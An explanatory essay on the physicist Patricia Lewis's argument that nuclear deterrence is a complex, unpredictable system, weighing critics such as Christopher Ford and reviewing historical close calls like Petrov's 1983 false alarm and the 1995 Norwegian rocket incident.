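# Patricia Lewis on complexity, uncertainty and risk in nuclear decision-making

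## Who Patricia Lewis is and the terms her argument uses

Patricia Lewis is a nuclear physicist by training who has worked on arms control since the 1980s. For about twelve years, until the end of 2024, she directed international security research at Chatham House, the London policy institute. Her argument about nuclear weapons starts from how people decide whether to use them. Officers, sensors, leaders and rival governments all react to one another, sometimes within minutes, and Lewis argues that nobody can predict how the whole system will behave in a crisis. If she is right, nobody can guarantee that nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, will keep working.

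Lewis borrows terms from physics, engineering and planning theory. Several of them ("complex", "chaotic", "wicked" and "risk") have narrower meanings in those fields than in ordinary speech.

### From physics to arms control

Lewis first learned about nuclear deterrence at age five, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to *Patricia Lewis* (2024), a magazine interview from her last weeks at Chatham House. Meridian's short biography, *Dr. Patricia M. Lewis*, lists a physics degree from Manchester and a doctorate in nuclear physics from Birmingham. She told Michal Onderco the rest of the story in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Patricia Lewis* (2022).

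After her doctorate she worked with disabled children in Calcutta and then lectured in physics at the University of Auckland. There, in the mid-1980s, when both superpowers had new missiles in Europe, she and two colleagues founded a New Zealand branch of Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. She came home intending to become a science journalist but joined VERTIC, a new London centre that studied how to verify whether states keep to their arms treaties, and later became its director. In 1997 she moved to Geneva, where she spent eleven years directing UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She was then deputy director of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, for three and a half years before joining Chatham House.

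She now works independently. SIPRI's *Governing Board* page lists her as a board member of the Stockholm peace research institute and as an adviser on space to the EU's diplomatic service. Her most relevant current post is co-chair of the Scientific Advisory Group of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The group elected her to the post in March 2023, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Her co-chair is the Princeton physicist Zia Mian.

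Lewis openly takes a side in the debate. She told Onderco that the ban treaty makes the world better and that nuclear weapons are useless for defence. She also called herself a big supporter of NATO, and said that preventing any further nuclear explosion matters more to her than disarmament itself. She expected some disarmament campaigners to dislike that.

### Who wrote what

Lewis said in the Wilson Center interview that "there is no Chatham House view on anything." Researchers there publish under their own names and may contradict one another. Her programme produced several papers on nuclear decisions, but she did not write all of them.

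Lewis wrote *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study of occasions when nuclear weapons were nearly used, with Benoît Pelopidas, Heather Williams and Sasan Aghlani. In 2018 she and her colleague Beyza Unal published a paper on cyber threats to nuclear weapons systems. She alone wrote the chapter "Nuclear weapons as a wicked problem in a complex world" for Steen and Njølstad's *Nuclear Disarmament* (2019). The editors paired it with a chapter by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press arguing that disarmament and strategic stability are incompatible.

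Lewis had a smaller part in *Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence in the 21st Century* (Borrie, Rost Rublee and colleagues, 2020), which she edited with Unal and Yasmin Afina. Eight other experts wrote the essays, and the claims about human rationality are John Borrie's.

Most of the definitions below come from *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022), the paper that deals most directly with complexity. Unal is the main author, and her co-authors are Julia Cournoyer, Calum Inverarity and Afina. Lewis did not write the paper, but they thank her for reading and commenting on drafts. Lewis uses the same vocabulary when she speaks, so the definitions are a fair guide to her meaning, though the wording is Unal and her co-authors'. Lewis also did not co-write *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023), a six-author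 paper that applies behavioural science to the same subject.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an attack by convincing the attacker that nuclear retaliation would outweigh any gain. Borrie describes the basic idea as seeking "to induce caution in others by threats of pain". For the threat to work, the defender must have weapons that would survive a first strike, and the attacker must believe the defender would use them. The attacker must also be able to rank the possible outcomes sensibly and act on that ranking, an assumption Borrie places at the core of the theory. Extended deterrence uses the same threat to protect allies, as the United States does for NATO, Japan and South Korea. Lewis distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which means using a threat to make somebody do something. When she spoke to Onderco in September 2022, she was unsure which of the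 two described Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine. Of the conditions for deterrence, she most questions whether the attacker would believe the threat, because she doubts that voters in a democracy would approve nuclear retaliation.

### Complex, complicated and chaotic systems

Unal and colleagues acknowledge that complex systems have no single definition. They define one as a moderate to large number of parts that interact non-linearly, meaning that an effect can be disproportionate to its cause. The behaviour of the whole comes from these interactions and cannot be inferred from the individual parts. In some complex systems, the parts also learn, changing what they do in response to one another.

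One of their examples is an ant colony. Each ant follows scent trails that other ants have left and adds its own. No ant has a plan, yet the colony finds food and changes its routes when something blocks them. A biologist could know everything about one ant and still not foresee what the colony will do.

A complicated system may have just as many parts as a complex one, but it behaves in a regular way, and enough analysis will explain it. A mechanical watch, for example, has well over a hundred pieces, and a watchmaker who understands each of them can predict what the hands will show tomorrow and work out which piece failed if they stop. The watchmaker still does not know some things, such as when the spring will break, but he knows what they are. Unal and colleagues call these "known unknowns". In a complex system people also face "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody had thought to look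 for.

Whether something counts as complex can depend on the question asked about it. Unal and colleagues use oil as an example. How much of it people consume might be a simple question of supply and demand, while its price could be a complex one. The same is true of nuclear forces. An early-warning satellite is a complicated machine that engineers can test. But they can't bench-test the complex system made up of the satellite, the officers who read its signals, the leaders they report to, and an adversary watching how those leaders react.

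Lewis gave Onderco her own version of non-linearity. Chatham House and Imperial College had been building a computer model of nuclear decisions, and she had learned from it that "quite often a small thing will have a large impact", while a large thing may have none. She gave no figures, so this is her impression. One would also expect this result from any model whose builders made the parts interact in this way.

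Chaotic systems are different again, and they can be very simple. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and feed the answer back in:

x(next) = 4x(1 − x)

Each number exactly determines the next, so chance plays no part. But two starting numbers that differ by one part in a million will usually give unrelated results after about twenty rounds, because the gap between them doubles, on average, each round.

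Unal and colleagues are imprecise when they write in the 2022 paper that in a chaotic system "there is no cause-and-effect relationship". Every step in the example has a cause, and the same start always leads to the same finish, but even a tiny measurement error makes long-range forecasting impossible. Unal and colleagues may have had in mind a management framework by David Snowden and Mary Boone, which they cite nearby. Snowden and Boone use "chaotic" in a different sense from the mathematical one, for an emergency so fluid that managers cannot tell what is causing what.

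The slip matters because Lewis needs only the claim that nobody could have predicted an accident, not the claim that nothing caused it. An accident that surprised everyone still has causes, and past nuclear scares are worth studying largely because investigators can often find those causes afterwards.

### Wicked problems

The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the term "wicked problem" in 1973 for a policy problem in which the parties disagree about what the problem is and no test can settle whether a solution has worked. "Wicked" here means resistant to solving, not evil.

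Such disagreement is common in nuclear policy. At a 2020 Chatham House webinar that Lewis chaired, the analyst Tong Zhao said that American officials present their low-yield nuclear weapons as a response to Russian strategy, while people in China see them as an American attempt to make nuclear use easier. An arms control proposal that solves the problem Washington sees may therefore not address the one Beijing sees.

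Unal and colleagues take six features of a wicked problem from Rittel and Webber. All six fit the question of whether a nuclear-armed state should adopt no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons unless someone else has used them first. China has made that pledge, but the United States has not. It stated in its 2018 policy review that deterring nuclear attack is not the sole purpose of its nuclear weapons.

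- People can explain the causes in several ways, and the explanation they choose settles the remedy. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists several reasons why a leader might strike first. One is a belief that an enemy attack is already on its way. Anyone who worries most about that will like the pledge, since it gives the other side less to fear. Another is the wish to save an ally from defeat, and anyone who thinks first of an ally facing invasion will object that the pledge takes away something that holds the invader back.
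- Solutions are good or bad, never true or false. No calculation can show that no first use is correct. It comes down to how much weight a government gives to its allies' safety against the danger of a panicked launch.
- There is no immediate or final test. Suppose Washington made the pledge and twenty quiet years followed. Supporters would credit the pledge, and opponents would credit the submarines that could still retaliate.
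- Every attempt has consequences, so trial and error will not work. A government can withdraw a pledge. It cannot so easily undo what others did in the meantime, for instance if a nervous ally had begun work on a bomb of its own.
- Each wicked problem may be a symptom of another. Nikolai Sokov, a specialist on Russian nuclear policy, pointed out at the same webinar that NATO relied on nuclear weapons in the Cold War because the Soviet Union could win a conventional one. Now Moscow believes that NATO has the conventional advantage, and Russia relies on nuclear weapons to offset it. An argument about first use is thus partly an argument about tanks and long-range missiles.
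- The decision-maker has no right to be wrong. City planners who put a bus lane in the wrong street can move it. A president who misjudges what a rival will make of the pledge, or of its absence, may not get a second try.

Rittel and Webber had ordinary public planning in mind, and by their criteria much policy on crime or housing is wicked too. Unal and colleagues themselves write that nuclear questions rest on political judgement "just like other policy issues". The evidence that nuclear policy is unusually dangerous is therefore the size of the possible harm, not the fact that the policy is wicked.

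Lewis draws mostly practical lessons from the idea. She told Onderco that each expert arrives with strong views about "the solution", but she thinks there are only many pathways towards sets of solutions, and nobody can be sure beforehand which will work. She gave an example from her years in Geneva. After states had negotiated a ban on nuclear tests, diplomats agreed that the next step would be a treaty on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. Those talks made no progress, and many other things went undone because everyone had agreed that the treaty would come next.

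### Risk and uncertainty

Lewis defines risk as engineers often do, as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. She said in the Wilson Center interview that the harm from nuclear weapons is always high, even from a small weapon used in the countryside or at sea. The probability is usually low, but it climbs steeply in a crisis, when false information and misread signals lead people to make mistakes.

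Because risk is the product of the two numbers, it can be large even when the probability is small. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war that kills ten million people is one in a thousand each year. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year. Small yearly chances also accumulate, as Bunn points out using the same one-in-a-thousand figure. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which at one in a thousand is about 9.5% over a century.

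All this assumes that somebody knows p. Uncertainty, in the strict sense, means that nobody does. A casino can check the odds on its roulette wheel against thousands of spins, but nobody can rerun a nuclear crisis, so estimates of the risk of nuclear war are only guesses. The guesses Bunn collects include John F. Kennedy's estimate of a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American agencies' estimate in 2022 of a 50% chance that Putin would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

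The long peace since 1945 does not narrow the range much. If the yearly chance of nuclear use had been one in a thousand throughout, the world would have had a 92% chance of reaching 2026 without it. At one in thirty, the chance would have been about 6%, which is low but not low enough to rule out the one-in-thirty figure. These calculations also depend on the risk being the same every year, which Lewis denies.

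If the yearly chance in the illustration could be anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the expected loss could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 deaths a year. So when Lewis calls the risk high, she is making a judgement about its rough size, which the formula cannot turn into a measurement. Chatham House's *Nuclear Deterrence Discourse* (2021) summarises a workshop at which most participants stressed the same difficulty in assessing nuclear risks.

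The harm is uncertain as well. Lewis and Mian (2025) write in *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* that the last UN study of the effects of nuclear war dates from 1989. In 2023 their advisory group called for a new study that would cover food, energy, health care and supply chains as well as climate. The General Assembly agreed in 2024, with only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voting against, and a 21-member panel will report in 2027.

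## Why deterrence might fail in ways nobody can predict

Lewis made her case at length in her 2019 chapter for *Nuclear Disarmament*. She made it more briefly in her 2022 Wilson Center interview and in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, which she wrote after the 2023 Munich Security Conference. The argument in the two shorter versions rests on four premises.

- Nuclear deterrence has many interacting parts. In the article Lewis calls the relations between nuclear-armed states a "highly dynamic, complex system set in an unstable environment", and compares managing them to coping with the weather.
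- Small events can set off large ones. She told Onderco that the superpowers were so nervous during the Cold War that "any small thing" could have triggered an all-out war.
- Leaders are not reliably rational, and they do not reliably understand one another. Lewis allows that nuclear weapons might deter between countries that agree on what the weapons mean and that both want to prevent war. She thinks this breaks down with a leader who sees the world quite differently.
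- The harm is always high, and the probability climbs in a crisis.

If all four hold, deterrence could fail in a way that nobody had thought to guard against. Lewis does not claim that deterrence never works. She told Onderco that in the Cold War each superpower's ability to destroy the other "created a seriousness" that helped keep them from all-out war.

### Complex forces or merely complicated ones

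Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, accepts only part of this account. In *Complexity and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, his remarks for a Chatham House event, Ford (2021) agreed that the international security environment is complex in the technical sense, because states differ, affect one another and change their behaviour in response. He doubted that any one country's forces and command system are complex in this sense. He would call them complicated instead, because their parts are connected but, in his view, do not adapt to one another much.

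Toton and Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, reach the opposite conclusion about American forces. They look for five properties of complex systems, listed by the physiologist Eugene Yates, in the forces of 1962. One is non-linearity, for which they cite a bomber crew that made a navigational error and flew thermonuclear weapons 1,300 miles towards Soviet airspace. Another is that parts can act without central direction, for which they cite a missile test that went ahead during the Cuban crisis without Washington's knowledge. They find all five properties, though by their own rule several would have been enough. A large hospital would probably pass the same test, so calling the forces a complex system proves little on its own.

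Much of this dispute is about where to draw the boundary of the system. Toton and Scouras point out that the American and Soviet forces, taken together as one system, may behave in ways that a study of the American forces alone would miss. Ford's doubts do not apply to that larger system, which is the one Lewis is discussing.

### Failures with no broken part

Deterrence is a property of the whole system, not of any single missile, radar or officer. Toton and Scouras infer that the risk of deterrence failing is also a property of the whole system. If they are right, engineers could test every component and find nothing wrong without ruling out a disaster. They compare this to air crashes in which something minor goes wrong and the pilots then make a series of decisions that are each sensible on their own but together lead to the crash.

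In a nuclear crisis, for example, one country might scatter its bombers so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them on the ground. Its rival sees the bombers leave and moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons for the same reason. The first country sees the missiles moving and raises its alert again. Both governments now believe that an attack is near, even though every radar has worked and every officer has followed orders.

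To show how a whole can behave unlike its parts, Toton and Scouras turn to slime mould, a mass of single cells that live separately until food runs short and then crawl off together as one body. Biologists looked for special cells that gave the lead and found none. Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel explained the behaviour with a mathematical model, which in simplified form has two equations:

∂n/∂t = ∇²n − χ∇·(n∇c)

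∇²c = −n

Here n is the density of cells, c is the concentration of a chemical they give off, and χ is how strongly the chemical attracts them. In the first equation, the ∇²n term describes cells spreading out at random, and the term with χ describes them moving towards the chemical. If n and c both double, the spreading term doubles but the attraction term quadruples, because it multiplies the two together. So spreading is stronger than attraction in a sparse colony, but attraction can become stronger as the colony gets more crowded.

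This example also counts against Lewis, in a way. Slime mould is a complex system, yet two equations explain when it gathers, so complexity alone does not make a system unpredictable. Biologists succeeded because they could grow many colonies and measure χ, but researchers cannot repeat and measure nuclear wars. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never occurred, and Toton and Scouras agree. Much of the unpredictability that worries Lewis may therefore come from a shortage of data.

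The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar view of hazardous technology by studying places such as nuclear power plants. His "normal accident" theory calls accidents normal when they result from a system's design, even if they are rare. They occur when the parts interact in ways that operators cannot follow at the time and the system is tightly coupled, meaning that it has no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anybody can step in. *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie's paper for a 2014 conference in Vienna, applies the theory to nuclear weapons and contrasts it with high reliability theory, which holds that good design, constant training and backup systems can make even very dangerous operations extremely safe.

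The two schools disagree about backups. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm on 1% of days, independently. If either sensor can raise the alert, false alerts occur on about 2% of days. If both must signal an attack, false alerts occur on only 0.01% of days, but an attack that one sensor misses raises no alert. If both sensors share a faulty power supply, they may fail together, and the 0.01% figure is wrong.

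In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the American record and found that the nuclear command fitted Perrow's description. This is serious evidence, but Perrow's theory is hard to refute because an accident confirms it and a long run without one can always mean that the accident has yet to come. Borrie writes that complex systems are not necessarily prone to catastrophe, and that their risk depends on how tightly they are coupled. Governments can loosen the coupling, for example by taking missiles off high alert so that a launch takes longer.

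### A threat with few parts

A defender of deterrence could answer that most of this machinery matters less than it seems, because retaliation requires only that some weapons survive and that somebody fires them. Lewis told Onderco that a British prime minister probably leaves a letter on board the submarine telling the crew what to do if they hear nothing more from London. An enemy that destroyed every radar and telephone line in Britain could therefore still face retaliation.

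This is a good objection. It also weakens Borrie's claim that deterrence requires tightly coupled control systems, because a government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait. But submarines deter only an enemy who is free to choose whether to attack. They do little to stop a government that believes missiles are already heading towards it, or a commander who acts without orders.

Complex systems can also be "quite resilient", as Ford puts it, though they occasionally shift dramatically. He argues that the United States reduces nuclear risk by keeping several kinds of delivery system and more than one warhead for each. This redundancy protects its ability to retaliate but does not protect it from a false alarm. Lewis herself says that in a non-linear system, something large may have no effect. The decades of nuclear scares that came to nothing could reflect luck or a system that absorbs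 most shocks, and the record does not show which.

A failure of deterrence can be unpredictable and still be unlikely. Nobody can predict who will win next week's lottery, but any given ticket will almost certainly lose. Lewis's first two premises imply only that governments may not see a failure coming, so her claim that the danger is large depends on what she says about leaders and crises.

### Leaders under pressure

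Borrie's essay in the 2020 collection Lewis co-edited gives the fullest support for her doubts about rationality. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject a low offer, although that costs them money. Borrie takes this as evidence that emotion can override self-interest. But emotion can equally help deterrence. Once a country's cities are in ruins, it gains very little by retaliating, so a purely rational victim might not do so. An attacker has more reason to fear a victim who will retaliate even against its own interests.

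Borrie also writes that people take more risks when they stand to gain than when they stand to lose, but the reverse is true. In the 1979 experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to a four-in-five chance of 4,000, but 92% preferred a four-in-five chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. This is worse for deterrence, because a leader who is losing a war or losing power faces a sure loss and may gamble to escape it. These were hypothetical choices about money, and nobody knows how far the results apply to a president with advisers in the room.

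Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to found deterrence theory, argued that deterrence can work even if leaders lack perfect control, through what he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". If both sides know that they could lose control of a crisis, both have a reason to back away early. Some governments apply a similar idea when they keep their nuclear plans vague. Unal and colleagues report that experts have not agreed whether the complexity of nuclear systems makes them more dangerous or helps them deter by creating uncertainty.

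But Schelling's threat works only if the chance of war is real. If every serious crisis carries a 2% chance of war, and this frightens both sides into settling, the chance of at least one war over ten such crises is about 18%. The threat also works only if leaders take the risk seriously. Borrie notes that people tend to treat unlikely events as impossible, and a leader who treats a 2% chance as zero will be no more cautious.

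Lewis's own evidence of irrationality is mainly Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it is weaker than the psychological evidence. She told Onderco that nuclear deterrence is part of general deterrence, so if general deterrence has failed, "everything's failed". That does not follow, because NATO had never promised to defend Ukraine, with or without nuclear weapons. Onderco then raised the argument that Putin had never attacked the Baltic states, which are NATO members. Lewis answered that those states are very worried and do not necessarily think they have protection. Their worry is real, but it does not show that NATO's threat has failed. The invasion shows that Putin would run large risks, but it is a poor test of whether that threat protects NATO's members.

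### Why a yearly figure misleads

A small difference in the annual risk of nuclear war becomes a large one over decades. In a hypothetical example, if the chance of war is 0.1% every year, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is about 5%. If it is 1% every year, the chance over the same period is about 39%.

Both calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. Suppose instead that 48 of the 50 years are calm, with a risk of 0.01% each, and that the other two each contain a grave crisis and carry a risk of 2.25%. The total risk is again about 5%, but about 90% of it comes from those two years. Anyone who estimated the total from a typical year would get a figure about ten times too low.

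An analyst who knew the risk for each year could add up the figures. But complexity creates a deeper problem, because what happens in one year changes the odds in later ones. After a scare, two governments may install a hotline, which lowers the risk, or they may build more missiles, which may raise it. Leaders who have come through one crisis may become more careful, or they may decide that crises are safe.

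Rough figures can still be useful. Borrie observes that most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing, or even one in 10,000, without needing a more exact figure. He also borrows Nassim Taleb's story of the turkey that grows more confident with every feeding until it is killed for Thanksgiving. The story is a fair warning against treating the years since 1945 as proof of safety, but it doesn't show when deterrence might fail, or whether it will.

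### Disarmament is unpredictable too

If nobody can predict how deterrence will work, the same may be true of giving it up. Lewis's chapter and the one by Lieber and Press appear under the same heading in *Nuclear Disarmament*, on strategic stability and deterrence at low numbers. Ford gives one reason to think, as Lieber and Press do, that disarmament and stability are incompatible. A state with a very small arsenal is exposed to any rival that cheats. A hidden stock of 20 warheads would change almost nothing if two countries kept 1,500 each, but it would triple one side's arsenal if they kept ten each.

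Ford went further in a talk he published on his website, New Paradigms Forum. He argued that arms negotiators usually look for the equivalent of a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which neither side can gain by changing course alone, and then fix it in a treaty. But in a complex system the best arrangement keeps changing. China's nuclear build-up affects what Washington and Moscow can agree on and what India thinks it needs, which in turn affects Pakistan. The number of pairs grows from one with two nuclear-armed states to 36 with nine. Ford called the lessons of complexity "probably pretty disastrous" for disarmament plans that consist of a set sequence of treaties.

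He does not conclude that disarmament is impossible. He wants governments to "tune" the system so that extreme events become less likely, above all by keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small. He also suggests adjustable treaties, such as one that lets the parties build more weapons if a state outside the treaty reaches a certain strength.

Complexity therefore favors neither side of the disarmament debate. Lewis's better argument is that a war fought with a few dozen warheads would kill far fewer people than one fought with thousands. Ford also says that smaller arsenals would limit the damage if deterrence failed. But small and vulnerable arsenals might make a war more likely, and nobody can tell from complexity alone which effect would be larger. Lewis told Onderco that deterrence would still be needed after nuclear disarmament, and would have to come from conventional forces,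 sanctions and other means.

### What Lewis would have governments do

Lewis's top priority is preventing nuclear use, but she does not treat risk reduction and disarmament as alternatives. She told Onderco that getting rid of the weapons is one way to remove the risk, and that nuclear-armed states will have to understand and acknowledge the risk before they disarm. She is open to different ways of reaching her goal, which is why she objected when diplomats treated the fissile material talks as the compulsory next step. Timing also matters a great deal to her. Diplomats were discussing landmines in the 1950s, but a ban came only in the 1990s.

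Lewis also draws a practical lesson from her comparison with the weather. In the Centrum Balticum article, she argues that the time to prepare for storms is when conditions are calm and nuclear relations are easy to manage. She thinks leaders instead lost their sense of urgency about arms control while relations were good after the Cold War. Even when relations are bad, she sees small things worth doing. When Russia suspended its part in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, the United States kept publishing the information the treaty required. Lewis called that smart and wanted Britain, France and China to consider similar steps.

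One could support most of this without any theory of complexity. The theory adds a reason to distrust any grand plan, including one for disarmament. Lewis and Ford largely agree on that point.

### Models and games

Lewis hoped that experiments could help governments choose among the possible paths. In the Wilson Center interview, she said that the model Chatham House and Imperial College were building used artificial intelligence, and that a game that would reflect the model was in development. Neither institution appears to have published the model's results, so outsiders cannot check what she says she learned from it.

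Chatham House's news release *International Security Programme wins prize for innovative nuclear negotiations game* (2024) describes "Nuclear Negotiator", a game in which the player tries to secure the strongest possible arms control treaty before a deadline. It may be the game Lewis had in mind, though the release credits the company Jollywise as co-developer and does not mention Imperial College. A game like this can teach people what a complex negotiation feels like, but it cannot show that real negotiations behave the same way, because its designers wrote the rules.

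*Technological complexity and risk reduction*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025), makes the more ambitious proposal that nuclear-armed states build "digital twins" of their decision-making, virtual models that continuously take in new data. Officials could rehearse crises on them, or replay a past scare with one thing changed, such as the quality of the intelligence. The network and an institute for AI research tried out an early prototype with experts between October 2024 and February 2025. The brief acknowledges that digital twins cannot predict the future, and warns that states might use them to plan for fighting a nuclear war, or suspect each other of doing so.

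Engineers keep a digital twin of a jet engine accurate by correcting it with data from sensors on the real engine, but no sensor can measure what a rival leader is thinking. Toton and Scouras recommend starting with much simpler models and using them to estimate how dangerous the known close calls of the Cuban crisis were, though nobody knows the right answer to that either. Simulations look more useful for finding routes to war that nobody had listed than for estimating the odds of any of them. A planner who finds such a route can try to block it without knowing how likely it is.

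## What past near nuclear uses show about human judgement

Planners can also look for routes to war in real crises. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Pelopidas and their co-authors collected 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which, they argue, someone came close to using nuclear weapons. They concluded that individuals had prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol, and that the world had also been lucky.

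### Thirteen close calls

Lewis and her co-authors looked for cases in which people contemplated nuclear use and nearly went through with it because of a misjudgement or misperception. They excluded accidents with the weapons themselves, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought each side had escalated as a deliberate hedge. Four of the 13 cases date from October and November 1962. The later ones include an Israeli minister's proposal in 1973 to prepare a nuclear demonstration, the failed Soviet coup of 1991 and two crises between India and Pakistan. Not every case fits the criterion well. In one, British bomber crews reportedly sat in their cockpits at five minutes' readiness on 27 October 1962, but nobody seems to have misread anything.

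The strongest case for individual judgement comes from the Soviet submarine B-59. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The US government had told Moscow about the charges, but Moscow had not passed this on to the crew. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and spoke of firing his nuclear torpedo. Three officers on board had to agree to a launch, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders. On the other three submarines in the squadron, a launch needed the agreement of only two officers.

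In other cases, something other than one person's judgement deserves most of the credit. On 3 June 1980 General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 incoming Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was due to tell Carter, Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system had detected them. A failed computer chip had caused the false alarm, and a cross-check between sensors exposed the error. American diplomats helped end both crises in South Asia. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives conservative engineering much of the credit for avoiding disaster.

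Lewis and Pelopidas relied on declassified documents, testimony and interviews, and they acknowledge that many of the cases are poorly documented. They warn that there may be many more than the 13 they found. Nine of the 13 involve the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and none comes from China, France or North Korea. This pattern may depend more on which governments release files or have been studied by researchers than on which have had the most near uses.

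Secrecy can also make an incident look worse than it was, since the closed files might show that the leaders were never alarmed. People have less reason to talk about their mistakes than about how they stopped a disaster. Since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, every case ended well. These cases can show that good judgement sometimes helped, but not how often people judge well.

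### Finding the critical nodes

Unal and colleagues studied three of the 13 incidents more closely. They reconstructed each one step by step and marked its "critical nodes", the points where a person or a machine could have acted differently. Then they sketched how events might have unfolded from those points. Two of the cases are from 1983, when relations between the superpowers were terrible, and one is from 1995, when they were fairly good. The comparison was meant to help them judge how much political tension matters.

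They do not estimate how likely any pathway was, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why tension matters. Suppose a false alarm leads to a launch only if four people in a row make the wrong choice. If each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of a launch is one in 10,000. If a crisis frightens all four so badly that each has an even chance of choosing wrongly, the chance of a launch rises to one in 16.

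### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was larger than those Norway had used before, and one of its stages came from a retired American tactical missile. It rose about 930 miles.

The first critical node was a letter that the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote on 21 December 1994 to neighbouring states, including Russia, to announce the rocket launch. It gave the coordinates of the launch site and the likely landing areas. The launch depended on the weather, so the ministry gave a window from 15 January to 10 February. A 1988 US–Soviet agreement required notice of ballistic missile launches but did not cover scientific rockets.

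The warning apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. By one account, the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the military, while US senator Pat Roberts said it got lost in the mail. General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, complained that Norway had given no precise time. Lewis and Pelopidas reply that the letter did, but they also describe it as giving a 27-day window. If the letter had reached the radar crews, they would probably have known what they were looking at.

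The second node was the early-warning radar station at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic. Its operators saw an object that resembled a Trident II, a missile that American submarines carry. Unal and colleagues attribute the mistake to the operators, because the equipment worked. This seems a little harsh, because General Anatoly Sokolov, a former commander of Russia's radar forces, said that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight.

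A single missile would have been an odd way to start a war, but Russian officers thought it might be meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before the main attack. They also considered that it might be aimed at the Kola Peninsula, where Russia kept nuclear submarines. The operators passed the warning on. If the attack had been real, waiting to see where the rocket was going would have left their leaders with less time to respond.

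The third node was the decision by President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and Kolesnikov. Each had a Cheget, a briefcase that connects its holder to the nuclear command network. In the usual account, Yeltsin received his within minutes. He and Kolesnikov talked by telephone and followed the rocket's track until they could see that it would land outside Russia, near Spitsbergen. If it had been heading for Russia, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, they might have had to decide how to respond before they knew whether it was an attack.

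This is the most famous part of the story and also the least certain. Experts told Unal and colleagues in confidence that, in another version, the briefcase was activated only the next day, to show Russia's readiness. It is also unclear what Yeltsin could have done with it, because scholars disagree about whether one briefcase was enough to order a launch. According to one analysis, the president could order retaliation only after the warning system had sent an attack signal and radars had confirmed it. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet rocket forces, said that the Cheget carries only the president's permission, and that crews at the General Staff's command posts must still carry out the launch.

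So several more things would have had to go wrong. The radar alarm and the failure to pass on the letter are better supported by evidence than the scene with the briefcase, and they are easier to fix.

### Two scares in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a sick colleague's shift at the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had detected reflected sunlight.

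Petrov later spoke of a "funny feeling" in his gut, but he also had reasons to doubt the warning. Five missiles were far too few for a first strike, and no radar had confirmed them. He had also spent several weeks debugging the system's main computer. Most of this comes from interviews he gave years later, because nobody kept a log that night. He may not have been the last barrier, since the system may have alerted the General Staff automatically, and officers there knew the satellites were unreliable.

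Some Soviet forces went on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise held that November to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the alert and advised his commander not to respond in kind. An American review in 1990 found that Perroots had acted on instinct rather than informed guidance. Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned later. His good advice may have depended partly on not knowing how far the Soviet alert went.

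The exercise also shows a leader using judgement without time pressure. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, worried beforehand about how Moscow would see such a realistic drill, and Reagan, who was originally due to take part, did not. The decision did not depend on gut feeling, and McFarlane had time to discuss it.

### Bias, noise and instinct

Bias is error in a consistent direction. The Soviet Union's Operation RYaN was an intelligence effort to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. The KGB told its officers in Britain to watch for signs such as blood banks paying high prices for blood. People ordered to find preparations for war tend to find some, an example of confirmation bias. Unal and colleagues also describe conformity bias, the tendency to obey authority without question. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 65% of participants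 gave what they thought was the maximum electric shock to another person because an experimenter told them to.

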